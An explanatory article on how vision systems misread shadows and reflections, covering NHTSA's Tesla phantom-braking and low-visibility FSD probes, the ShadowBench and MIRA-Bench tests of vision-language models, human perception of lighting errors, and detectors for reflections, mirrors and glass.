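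NHTSA (2022) had 758 reports of unexpected braking when it wrote to Tesla on 4 May, in a letter that became public in June. NHTSA asked for Tesla's tests of how its cameras perform with reflections from different materials and shapes, shadow patterns, and glare on the horizon. The same request covered metal bridges, oncoming and crossing traffic, large trucks, frequent steering, and dirt or heavy rain on the camera, so NHTSA was treating shadows as one possible cause among many. It also asked for the video of each incident, the object the car had detected, and an explanation of every condition that could cause unnecessary braking.

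The investigation ended on 29 June 2026. The table compares the opening figures with those in the closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

| | February 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered (2021 and 2022 models) | about 416,000 | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 354 | 1,182 |
| Incidents reported by Tesla | not yet known | 25,731 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Injuries | 0 | 0 |

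In the closing document, NHTSA gives the number of complaints when the investigation opened as 314, not 354, and doesn't explain the difference. Without duplicates, the two sources together contain 25,900 incidents. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the incidents, they came from about 0.5% of the cars, with an average of seven per car. This would fit the owners' accounts of repeated braking and suggest that something about particular cars, routes or drivers made a report more likely.

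Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some cars braked harder. Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA requests Tesla response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* repeats one owner's account, first reported by Reuters, of a drop from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, a deceleration of at least 4.9 metres per second squared, or half the acceleration of gravity.

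The short distance lost during braking helps explain why nobody crashed. A car that loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds falls about 7 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind starts with a gap of about 63 metres, so about 56 metres remain. The gap then keeps shrinking by about 7 metres a second until one of the drivers reacts. NHTSA likewise concluded that the cars had not lost enough distance to the vehicles behind to cause a collision, and that they had stayed in their lanes.

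Reports had also become rare, with 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first part of 2026. NHTSA cited the low hazard when it closed the case, and added that the closure did not rule out a safety defect.

The absence of crashes applies only to the incidents in this investigation. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* concerns two cars that stopped completely on freeways before other vehicles hit them. The cars in NHTSA's braking complaints slowed but did not stop, so the fatal crashes may have a different cause. TechRadar's headline mentions no visual trigger.

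### Whether shadows were to blame

The best official evidence that shadows caused the braking is one sentence in NHTSA's closing document, where the agency wrote that many complaints described sunny conditions with shadows on the roadway. NHTSA didn't say how many, and it didn't mention bridges. No official finding or published log confirms that a shadow, under a bridge or elsewhere, made a Tesla brake.

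Even an exact count of complaints that mention shadows would not show whether shadows make braking more likely. Suppose 60 out of 100 incidents happened with shadows on the road. If shadows are also present during 60% of all highway driving with cruise control on, braking is equally likely with and without them. If they are present during only 20% of it, braking is six times as likely with shadows as without (60/20 against 40/80). NHTSA published no such comparison. Sunny days also bring glare and shimmering hot air, so a real link with sunshine could have a cause other than shadows. After a sudden stop on an empty road, a driver looking for an explanation may also blame a shadow because nothing else is in sight.

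Shadows remain a plausible trigger for phantom braking, since they can make a network misread a traffic sign, and detectors sometimes mark objects in reflections on water. But the sign attack used specially chosen shadows on a real sign. To cause phantom braking, an ordinary shadow would have to make a network detect an obstacle on an empty road.

Tesla has data that could help settle the question. In July 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024) referred to 148 video clips that Tesla had classified in one of its investigations as false positive slowdowns, meaning the car slowed for no good reason. NHTSA asked for the speed, duration and deceleration in each clip. For the wider set of incidents, it again asked what object the car had detected.

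With such a clip, engineers could digitally lighten the shadow and run both versions through the software the car had at the time. If the false object disappeared when the shadow was lightened, but not when another part of the picture was changed by the same amount, the shadow would be the likely cause. It is not publicly known whether Tesla has tried this. In October 2024 the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its final response permanently confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that releasing them would give competitors details of the company's software and of how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand.

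The loss of radar has somewhat better support as a contributing cause. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the move to cameras alone in mid-2021. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported in 2022 that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars also noticed more phantom braking after the camera-only software update. Their reports are useful because they compare the same cars before and after the change, but they rely on owners' impressions rather than counts. The radar and shadow explanations could both be true, since a shadow could fool the cameras in cars with or without radar, and radar could have prevented the braking. But removing radar would make any false detection more likely to cause braking, so the timing doesn't show what the cameras misread.

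Some false alarms had causes unrelated to the scene. In October 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its FSD test software within a day of releasing it, after drivers complained of false collision warnings. According to InsideEVs, a car news site, Musk attributed the problem to a power-saving mode that interfered with FSD. Collision warnings come from a different function than the slowdowns in NHTSA's closing document, which happened only when cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. But a driver on a sunny road could easily have blamed a shadow for a software fault of this kind.

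Publicity affected the number of complaints too. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a 2021 recall, the opening of its own investigation and media coverage. Publicity can make a problem seem to grow faster than it does, and may lead owners to repeat an explanation they have read, but it can't explain why the cars braked.

The decline in reports after 2022 doesn't show what caused the braking either. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected slowdowns. These and later updates may have worked, although some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. Roads have as many shadows as before, so if shadows did cause the braking, the software must have become better at handling them. Engineers could have done this by training the network on more shadowed roads, or by making the software require more confidence before braking, which would reduce false alarms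 from every source.

### Sun glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating the opposite failure in Tesla's software, where a car doesn't react in time to something real. It opened this case in October 2024 after four reported crashes with FSD in use, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, and Just Auto, an industry news service, reported that the agency was examining whether six more crashes might be connected.

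NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes glare and airborne obscurants, such as dust or fog, as conditions in which camera performance "degrades significantly". When Tesla moved to cameras alone, it added software meant to detect a poor view and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In all of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

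Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. Tesla has also said that a new way of reading the camera sensor, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had introduced the change or which cars had it.

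These crashes involved glare, fog and dust rather than shadows or reflections, so they don't support the shadow explanation for phantom braking. Direct sun can overexpose part of a picture, and fog and dust reduce contrast, but a hard shadow can leave the picture sharp and well exposed. Software that detects degraded images may therefore not flag a picture in which the network mistakes a shadow for an object.

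Attribution was easier here than for braking on an empty road, partly because there was a real vehicle or person that the car should have detected. The data still have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company may receive nothing about some of the worst crashes.

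In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage required before it can pursue a recall. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars. On 2 July it sent Tesla a new request in 24 parts. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request demands an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which may show what Tesla's engineers thought about removing radar. Most answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla more time for some of them. The investigation was still open at the date of the memo.

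## Telling which way a shadow should fall

Networks should ignore shadows on traffic signs and roads, but shadows also show where the light is coming from, because they fall on the side of an object that faces away from it. Someone who sees one lamp post's shadow stretching to the left can tell roughly where the sun is and where the next lamp post's shadow must fall. ShadowBench, the test by Morita and colleagues, measures whether vision-language models (VLMs) can do the same. Most could read the direction of a shadow in the picture, but nearly all did poorly when they had to work out where a missing shadow would fall or whether a visible one fitted the scene.

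### Three versions of each photograph

ShadowBench starts from pairs of real photographs, one of an empty background and one of the same place after someone has put an object there. Where the object's shadow falls, the second picture is darker. Morita and colleagues calculate the strength of the shadow at each pixel as

α = 1 − (brightness with the object) / (brightness without it)

and set α to zero wherever the second picture is no darker than the first. Suppose a patch of floor has a brightness of 0.60 in the empty picture and 0.24 beside the object. Then α = 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.6. The floor's reflectance is the same in both pictures, so it largely cancels out and leaves only the loss of light. This means the researchers can put the same shadow on a different part of the floor. A paler patch of 0.80, for example, becomes 0.80 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32.

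They then build three versions of each scene on the empty background:

- The correct version has the object and its own shadow.
- The shadow-free version has the object alone.
- The mirrored version has the object and its shadow flipped left to right together, while the background stays as it was.

Flipping the object and its shadow together keeps the shadow's shape right for the object, but the shadow's direction then conflicts with other cues in the scene, such as the shadows of other objects or the bright side of a wall. The flip turned the shadow by at least 90 degrees in 85.4% of the scenes, and by a median of 153 degrees, so most of the errors in direction are large. If the flipped object seemed to float or cut through something, an annotator moved it to the nearest plausible spot.

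Of 2,715 scenes, 1,098 passed an automatic check that the camera, background and lighting had not changed between the two photographs. Three annotators then rejected scenes with badly cut-out objects or poor photographs, leaving 458. They also marked the point at the foot of each object where its shadow starts. The true direction runs from the average of their three marks to the centre of the shadow.

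There are three tasks, and in each one a red highlight marks the object in question:

1. **Reading.** The model gets the correct version and says which way the shadow points. It chooses between left and right, between left, down and right, or among five directions that include the two lower diagonals.
2. **Inferring.** The model gets the shadow-free version and says which way the shadow would point. The options are again left, down and right, so the drop from the three-way reading score shows the effect of removing the shadow.
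3. **Judging.** The model says whether the shadow in a single picture fits the scene. In a separate two-alternative test, it gets the correct and mirrored versions side by side and picks the correct one.

### Scores of models and people

In June 2026, Morita and colleagues tested 19 openly available VLMs with 2 to 78 billion weights, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, three master's students each answered the same questions on 80 randomly chosen scenes per task. The table shows the scores as percentages.

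| Task | Guessing | Best open model | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, two directions | 50.0 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 97.6 |
| Reading, three directions | 33.3 | 86.8 | 81.7 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| Reading, five directions | 20.0 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 | 84.7 |
| Inferring, three directions | 33.3 | 43.8 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 85.7 |
| Judging, yes or no | 50.0 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 92.6 |
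| Judging, two alternatives | 50.0 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 90.9 |

Larger models tend to judge shadow direction better. In Google's open Gemma 4 family, the two-way score rises from 70% for the smallest model to 90% for the largest, and two of the smallest models in the test scored exactly 50%. One exception is InternVL3-78B, the largest open model in the test, which scored only 68%. Even models that score well are imprecise. In a preliminary test, five models had to give the direction of a visible shadow as an hour on a clock face. The best model gave the right hour for 31% of the shadows, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

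Removing the shadow has a much larger effect. Gemma-4-31B drops from 86.8% to 42.0%, although the question has the same three options. Gemini 3.1 Pro does best without the shadow but is still 35 points below the students. Most open models fall to within a few points of chance. Morita and colleagues describe every model this way, but GPT-5 and Gemini are 13 and 17 points above chance.

The human scores come from three master's students, who may not represent people in general. A score of 86% on 80 scenes also has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. But the gaps in inferring and judging are 28 points or more, too large for sampling error to explain.

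### Constant answers and a weak signal

Many of the low scores come from models that give the same answer to nearly every question. When asked to infer a direction, 14 of the 19 open models chose a single direction for at least 80% of the scenes, and 13 of those chose "right". Shuffling the options left the average score at 35.6%, so this bias doesn't depend on where "right" appears in the list.

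ShadowBench uses balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on shadows that should fall left, down and right. Always giving the most common answer therefore scores no higher than always giving any other. Gemma-4-26B, for example, was correct on 10% of the left shadows, 28% of the down shadows and 93% of the right shadows, for a score of about 44%. A model that always answered "right" would get 0%, 0% and 100%, for a score of 33.3%.

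On the yes-or-no question, most models classified almost every shadow as fitting the scene, and a few classified almost none that way. But Gemma-4-31B split its answers evenly and still scored only 51.3%, so a bias toward one answer can't explain every failure.

In the two-alternative test, 11 of the 19 open models picked the same side at least 90% of the time. Because each pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks one side never gets both right. Random guessing would get both orders right for 25% of pairs. The median for the models was 4.85%, while Gemini reached 45.5%.

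Morita and colleagues' figures suggest that several models have a weak sense of which shadow is right, but that a preference for one side usually overrides it. They conclude instead that Gemini is the only model to exceed chance here, and that the constant answers don't hide any sensitivity to the shadow. GPT-5 was right in both orders for 17.2% of the 458 pairs, or 79 pairs. Its overall score of 54.1% means it was wrong in both orders for about 41 pairs and right in only one order for the other 338. If its choices had nothing to do with the shadow, it should be right twice about as often as it is wrong twice. A split as uneven as 79 to 41 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The same calculation gives similar results for Gemma-4-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B.

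### Missing shadows and rotated shadows

A model could fail the two-alternative test because it ignores shadows altogether. To check this, the researchers paired the correct version with the shadow-free one and again asked which was correct. The open models averaged 80%, and the best two reached 93%, compared with an average of 51% when both pictures had a shadow. Most models can therefore tell that an object on the ground should have a shadow, but not which way the shadow should point. The 80% may overstate this ability, because a model could simply prefer the picture with more in it.

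The mirrored version has a weakness too. Flipping the object also flips the light and dark sides of its surface, so the object and its shadow still match. A model that compared only those two would detect no error. Morita and colleagues therefore made another set of wrong pictures by rotating only the shadow, around the foot of the object. The open models' average rose to 64%. However, a rotated shadow usually has a shape that the object couldn't cast under any light, so a model can reject it without using the rest of the scene.

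To remove that clue, the researchers had an image editing model redraw each rotated shadow in a more natural shape. The editing model worked on a white canvas so it couldn't use the scene to correct the shadow's direction. Only 98 of the 1,374 redrawn pictures had no visible flaws, and the models' average on those fell to 52.3%. Their success with the rotated shadows therefore came mostly from odd shapes and editing flaws. On a cleaned-up set of 112 rotated shadows, people scored 94.4% and the models scored 57.1%.

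### Prompts for step-by-step reasoning

VLMs often do better on multi-step problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Morita and colleagues tried two such prompts on the 19 open models: a general instruction to reason step by step, and one that pointed to the relevant clues, such as neighbouring shadows, the sky and the lighting.

Each prompt raised the average inferring score by only 0.4 points, from 35.6% to 36.0%. In the two-alternative test, the general prompt lowered the average by 1.0 point and the detailed one by 0.4. Individual models' scores changed more, in both directions. The detailed prompt raised Gemma-4-12B's inferring score by 7.5 points and lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's by 7.6. The results don't cover GPT-5 or Gemini, the two models with the best inferring scores, so they don't show whether better reasoning would help the strongest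 models.

### Having an image generation model draw the shadow

Image generation models have to put shadows somewhere whenever they draw an object on the ground. Morita and colleagues therefore tested whether a VLM could use one to find the missing direction:

1. The VLM gets the shadow-free picture and writes a request to add the object's shadow, without saying which way it should fall.
2. An image editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, draws a shadow.
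3. The same VLM reads the direction of the drawn shadow.

The open models' average on the inferring task rose from 35.6% to 58.9%. All 19 improved, although one of the smallest gained only 0.6 points. Gemma-4-31B, a good reader, went from 42.0% to 79.7%, close to the students' 85.7%.

Splitting the task into drawing and reading might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers took ten of the models and replaced the editor's shadow with one whose direction they chose:

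| Source of the shadow's direction | Agreement with the true direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 30.7 |
| The true direction | 67.9 |
| Chosen by FLUX.1 Kontext | 65.0 |

When the shadow was placed in a random direction, the models did no better than chance at naming the true direction, though they named the direction of the shadow they saw 53.9% of the time. When it was placed in the true direction, they reached 67.9%, and their remaining errors came from misreading the shadow. They came within three percentage points of that when the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext placed the shadow. The gain therefore came from the editor's choice of direction, not from splitting the task in two.

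Three human annotators who didn't know the true directions also checked the drawn shadows directly. They found that FLUX.1 Kontext had drawn the shadow in the correct direction, out of three options, in 85.9% of scenes. When given mirrored pictures and asked to make the shadow fit the lighting, the model did so in 83.2% of them. Three other image models also did much better than chance, scoring between 61% and 79% with Gemma-4-31B as the reader, so the ability isn't specific to FLUX.1 Kontext.

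The researchers used the same method for judging. FLUX.1 Kontext drew the shadow that the scene should have, and the VLM picked whichever of the correct and mirrored pictures matched the drawing. The average rose from 51.4% to 73.5%. But the VLM could have matched the objects and ignored the shadows if the editor started from the shadow-free picture, as it did for inferring. The drawing would then show the object in its original orientation, which only the correct picture shares, because the mirrored one flips the object as well. Morita and colleagues describe no control for this, such as asking the VLM to match a drawing without a shadow. The gain in inferring is stronger evidence because the VLM must name a direction in that task.

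### Whether the missing ability is knowledge

Morita and colleagues conclude that VLMs lack knowledge of how light and shadows relate, rather than the ability to reason about it, because prompting for reasoning didn't help but using a model that already had the knowledge did. They attribute this gap to training.

However, their experiments allow another explanation. To infer a shadow's direction, a model must detect clues such as the bright side of the object or a shadow in the background, relate those clues to the light, and apply that relationship to the object. FLUX.1 Kontext takes over all three steps at once. Its success shows that the picture contains enough information, but not which step the VLMs fail at.

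The models may well fail at the first step, because many VLMs compress an image heavily before the language model receives it, and faint shading could get lost. The researchers checked that three models can detect a visible shadow. As they made the shadow stronger, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from reporting it 32% of the time to 94%. But this check used the object's own shadow, which is missing from the inferring task, so it didn't test whether the models notice the subtler clues that remain.

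A researcher could separate these explanations by telling the VLM in words that the light comes from the upper left, then asking where the shadow falls. If the model answered correctly, it would have the rule but have trouble finding the light. If it failed, it would lack either the rule or the ability to apply it. ShadowBench doesn't include such a test.

The researchers also limit their claim to one physical relation, the direction of a cast shadow in the picture. They did not test soft shadows, several light sources or reflections. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most capable models they tested, so the scores are weak evidence about models released since.

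### How well people notice wrong shadows and reflections

The students' score of 90.9% seems to conflict with older research in which people often missed lighting errors. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001) showed people groups of 4, 9 or 12 cubes. In half the displays, one cube was lit from a different direction than the others. When all the cubes had the same orientation, people detected the odd one about 90% of the time, even when the display lasted only 120 milliseconds.

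But people could find the oddly lit cube by looking for a different pattern of light and dark faces, without considering the light. When the cubes pointed in random directions, this no longer worked, and average accuracy reached 65% at most (guessing would give 50%). Ostrovsky and colleagues also edited photographs of real scenes so that the lighting directions differed by an average of 90 degrees, then showed people each edited scene and an unedited one in turn. After one second with each picture, people were not reliably better than chance at choosing the edited one. After five seconds they reached 70%. In preliminary tests, people who knew only that one picture was "doctored" stayed at chance even with five seconds.

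These viewers had to search a whole scene in limited time, while ShadowBench marks the object. But people also struggle when they know where to look and have unlimited time. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes and asked whether a particular lamp post's shadow was consistent with the other shadows. Half the scenes were correct. People got 61% right overall. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but rejected only 46% of the wrong ones, so like many VLMs they tended to say that a shadow was correct.

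Every scene contained enough information for a perfect score. Light travels in straight lines, so a line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads towards the light. In a photograph with one light source, all such lines meet at a single point, which may lie outside the frame. If the line for one object misses that point, its shadow is wrong. Image forensics software uses this method, but the results suggest that people don't.

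In a second experiment by Nightingale and colleagues, people rotated the lamp post's shadow to where they thought it belonged. They placed 51% of the shadows within 10 degrees of the right position, compared with fewer than 6% for random placement. The shadow's shape may have helped them, since it matched the lamp post only in the correct position. In a third experiment, every shadow had a shape that the lamp post could cast, and people chose among 11 versions of the scene. They picked the right one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing, and came within one step of it 55% of the time.

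Reflections gave similar results. Here people judged whether a street sign's reflection in a building front fitted the other reflections. The lines that join objects to their reflections also meet at one point in a photograph, so the researchers could measure how far the altered reflection was off:

| Average error in the altered reflection | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1° | 50 |
| 2.4° | 62 |
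| 3.5° | 73 |

The first set of scenes also differed from the other two in where the lines met, so the angle may not explain the whole difference. The last two sets differed only in the size of the error.

The size of the error also helps reconcile these results with ShadowBench. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017) describes an experiment by Farid and Bravo with simple computer-generated shapes. People identified the altered scenes almost 100% of the time when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lights on the same side of the room. Most mirrored shadows in ShadowBench are closer to the opposite-direction case. Its inferring task is also coarse, because the answer only has to fall in the correct range out of three broad ones. Someone who places a shadow 20 degrees off will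 usually still answer correctly.

People therefore have a rough sense of where a shadow belongs, which is enough for ShadowBench but not for detecting subtle errors. VLMs do poorly even on the large errors. ShadowBench doesn't measure the gap between people and models on shadows that are only 10 or 20 degrees off, but it would probably be smaller, because people's scores would fall towards chance.

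People may misjudge shadows because their vision filters them out at an early stage. Nightingale and colleagues review research suggesting that it does this so that it can recognise objects in any light. This would help people read a half-shaded traffic sign, but leave them with little detail for judging the shadow itself. Ostrovsky and colleagues propose that people can estimate the light's direction in one part of a scene but don't compare estimates across it. For most of human evolution the sun was the only strong light source, so the estimates always agreed and comparing them had little benefit.

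### Whether image generation models get shadows right

If VLMs are to borrow shadows from image generation models, those shadows have to be right, but earlier research suggested that they often weren't. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) tested whether geometry alone could distinguish generated pictures from photographs. They trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and kept the pictures it couldn't tell apart. An existing program then outlined the objects and their shadows. A second classifier used only these outlines, with no colour or texture, to classify each picture as real or generated.

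The outline classifier scored an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed set of indoor and outdoor pictures, which means it would rate a randomly chosen generated picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen photograph 80% of the time. The pixel classifier scored 0.49 on the same set, where 0.5 is guessing. Sarkar and colleagues trained the outline classifier on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but it also worked on most of the others they tried, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

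This method shows that the shadows in generated pictures differ from those in photographs, but doesn't measure how many are physically wrong. The difference could arise because generated pictures have more or larger shadows, or because the outlining program makes different mistakes on them. But in the examples Sarkar and colleagues examined, the areas that most influenced the classifier contained physical errors, such as two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources.

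Newer tests are more favourable, at least to the best models. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, each pair showing a scene with a light source on and off. It had image editing models make the same change and compared the results with the real photographs. The models differed considerably, but the best came very close to the real lighting. All of them made more errors in areas that received less light from the source.

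*Shedding Light* (2026) instead has models fill blank areas of a photograph with balls. The shading on each ball shows the direction of the light, and comparing two balls in one picture helps show whether a model has inferred the scene's lighting or only matched the nearby pixels. Errors tended to be smaller when the light came straight from the front, though this pattern was weaker in the top-performing models, including FLUX.1 Fill, a relative of the editor in ShadowBench.

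Following an instruction about light is a separate skill. *LGTM* (2026) reports that a text-to-image model, when asked for a cat lit from the left, put the shadow on the correct side in 52.8% of its pictures, about the rate expected by chance. Adjusting the random noise the model starts from raised this to 79.0%. The unadjusted model's shadows may still have been consistent with the rest of each picture, since the test measured only whether they followed the request. In ShadowBench, by contrast, the editor worked from a real photograph and got no instruction about direction.

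The older and newer results also differ in how precise a shadow has to be. In the test where FLUX.1 Kontext scored 85.9%, a shadow was correct if it fell in the right one of three ranges, each at least 90 degrees wide. A shadow could be 30 degrees off and still count, while in a photograph with several other shadows an error of that size would be easy to find by drawing the lines back to the light. *PICABench* (2025), a test of image editing, is stricter and requires a shadow's length, softness and direction to all fit the main light source. It lists missing and misaligned shadows among the typical failures. There is therefore good evidence that image generation models can get a shadow's rough direction right, which is all a VLM needs for the inferring task, but weaker evidence that they can get the exact geometry right.

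## Mirrors, glass and water

A reflection adds what looks like a complete object where there is none, whereas a shadow changes how a surface looks. An object detector can correctly label the reflection as a boat or a chair and still be wrong about what is in the scene. On an uncrewed boat, this error could make the steering software avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist.

### Boats and their reflections

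Calm water often shows an upside-down copy of every boat on it. In a 2024 competition for software that outlines obstacles on water, scores fell from 80% in moderately reflective scenes to below 40% in highly reflective ones, though the scenes may also have differed in other ways, such as how crowded they were. To isolate the effect of reflections, Yalcin and Ekenel (2024), in *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection*, collected 152 photographs showing 490 boats and compared them with copies that lacked the reflections. They erased the reflections by inpainting, in which a network fills part of a picture with plausible content, in this case plain water.

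They then ran eight detectors on both versions. A detection counts as correct if its box matches the true box closely enough, usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a boat fills a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and its reflection extends another 30 pixels below, a box around both has an IoU of 4,000/7,000, or 0.57. That passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75.

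Boxes like this one seem to have been common. Erasing the reflections reduced the false detections of Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, from 7,571 to 6,958 at a threshold of 0.5. Correct detections rose only from 390 to 404 at that threshold, but from 169 to 244 at 0.75, so the reflections had shifted many boxes around real boats as well as producing extra ones. All seven convolutional detectors improved, by 1.2 to 9.6 points on a 100-point score that averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Even after training on pictures of lakes, rivers and seas, Faster R-CNN still gained 4 points when the reflections were erased.

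The eighth detector, a transformer called Co-DETR, was the most accurate. Its score fell slightly, from 60.1 to 58.3, although it made fewer false detections (12,433 instead of 14,120). But the inpainting sometimes extended a boat's hull downwards, so a box that fitted the original boat no longer fitted the edited one.

The false detections are so numerous because Yalcin and Ekenel kept every box, however low its confidence score. Co-DETR's 14,120 amount to 93 per photograph. With a typical confidence threshold of 0.3, only 344 remain, or about two per photograph, but 55 of the 483 correct detections disappear too. Yalcin and Ekenel consider that loss unsafe, so they designed a filter that discards boxes more selectively:

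1. For each pixel, add up the confidence scores of all the boxes that cover it. Real boats usually get higher totals than their reflections.
2. Move each box up slightly and check whether the average total inside it rises.
3. If it does, and the box's own confidence is below 0.3, discard the box as a reflection.

The filter removed 4,892 of Co-DETR's false detections (34.6%), leaving 9,228, and lost only eight correct ones. Erasing the reflections themselves removed only 1,687 false detections, so most of the boxes the filter discarded were probably not reflections. The filter also keeps every box with a confidence of 0.3 or more, including the 344 false ones, so it would not help a boat that already ignores boxes below that threshold.

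### Training a detector to tell real from reflected

Ordinary detectors have no way to report that something is a reflection, because their training data label a boat and its reflection in the same way or leave the reflection out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reflected Object Detection*, collected 21,059 images of ten everyday objects, such as chairs, cups and carrots, and labelled each object as real or reflected. They gave five existing detectors an extra output for this label and added a third term to the training penalty:

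total penalty = category error + box error + λ × real-or-reflected error

The number λ sets how much the new term counts.

The best of the five, based on the detector YOLOv10, reached an average precision of 0.77 for identifying an object's category and 0.79 for telling whether it was real or reflected, where 1 is perfect. When both had to be right, the score was 0.59. Average precision also depends on finding the object and ranking the detections well, so 0.5 isn't the chance level. Giving the real-or-reflected term more weight didn't help, and the combined score was highest at λ = 1.

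In Wu and colleagues' examples, the detectors failed on reflections that were dim or lacked texture, and on mirrors whose reflected background resembled the real one. The second kind of error suggests that the detectors relied partly on contrast between an object's surroundings and the rest of the picture. Testing them on pictures cropped to the inside of the mirror would show how much they depend on this contrast.

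### Finding the mirror or the glass

Another approach is to find the reflecting surface first. *Glass Surface Detection* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the cues that earlier mirror detectors used. One is contrast at the border, where the wallpaper or tiles stop abruptly and a different scene begins. Another is symmetry, because many objects appear both in the room and in the mirror. Some networks search for pairs of similar areas, and one compares the picture with a flipped copy of itself. Others use context, since mirrors often hang above sinks and dressers. None of these cues is reliable alone. An open doorway also has a frame and a sudden change of content, and symmetry doesn't help when the reflected object is outside the picture.

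Glass is harder to find because it often has no clear border and mixes the reflection with the scene behind it. Detectors have used window frames, the double reflections from the two faces of a pane, and extra sensors for depth, heat or polarised light. Yan and colleagues instead take two photographs in quick succession, one with a flash and one without. When someone in a lit room photographs a dark garden through a window, the flash lights up the garden and the reflection of the room fades. If the pane reflects 8% of the light and the garden's brightness rises from 0.02 to 0.3 while the room stays at 0.5, the reflection's share of the light coming from the pane falls from about two thirds to one eighth. When the photographer is on the dark side, the flash lights the objects in front of the glass and their reflection appears. These changes help distinguish glass from a bare wall or an empty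 frame, which shows neither.

One network for detecting glass takes two photographs of a scene, one with flash and one without, and subtracts the features of one from those of the other to find where reflections appear or disappear. On the researchers' own collection of 3,312 pairs, the area it marked as glass had an IoU (intersection over union) of 86.5% with the true area. The best competing method, trained on the same pairs, reached 84.7%. SAM 3, a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, reached 82.7% using only the photographs without flash, although it had no training on this collection. The pairs favour the new method because the researchers built the collection around reflections that appear or disappear. On two older collections of single photographs, the network was two to three points behind the best method.

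Mirror and glass detectors output only an outline of the surface. If a chair appears in a mirror, a robot can't tell from even a perfect outline where the real chair is, or whether it is the one the robot can see on its left or another one behind the robot. The outline of a window can contain both a real chair behind the glass and the reflection of one in front of it, and it doesn't separate the two.

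### MIRA-Bench

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, test whether VLMs can do more than find the mirror. Their test, MIRA-Bench, has 14,140 questions about 1,011 images from 525 scenes. Most scenes contain flat mirrors or glass, but some have convex road mirrors, car wing mirrors, water or screens. Just over half of the images come from existing collections, and the researchers took the other 430 with a depth camera. Every image has a depth map giving the measured distance at each pixel. The 14,140 total includes many repeated questions that differ only in how the object is marked, for example with a drawn box or with coordinates.

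The eight tasks fall into three levels. An example from each shows how they build on one another:

- **Perception:** Which object in the room is the same as this object in the mirror?
- **Spatial reasoning:** Where is the real object that appears in the mirror, relative to another object in the room? The answer must state left or right, above or below, and in front or behind (or "aligned" in any of the three).
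- **Decision-making:** How should the camera move to get a better view of an object that is visible in the mirror? The options include moving forward and turning around.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the ten models. It also gives two figures for people, one for photographs alone and one for photographs with depth maps.

| Task | Guessing | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | People |
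|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly visible, reflected or both | 12.3 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 37.4 | 85.1 / 92.3 |
| Matching objects with reflections | 15.0 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 82.3 / 90.5 |
| Real position of a reflected object | 3.7 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 | 79.3 / 85.0 |
| Counting objects in a given direction | 2.5 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 78.0 / 80.2 |
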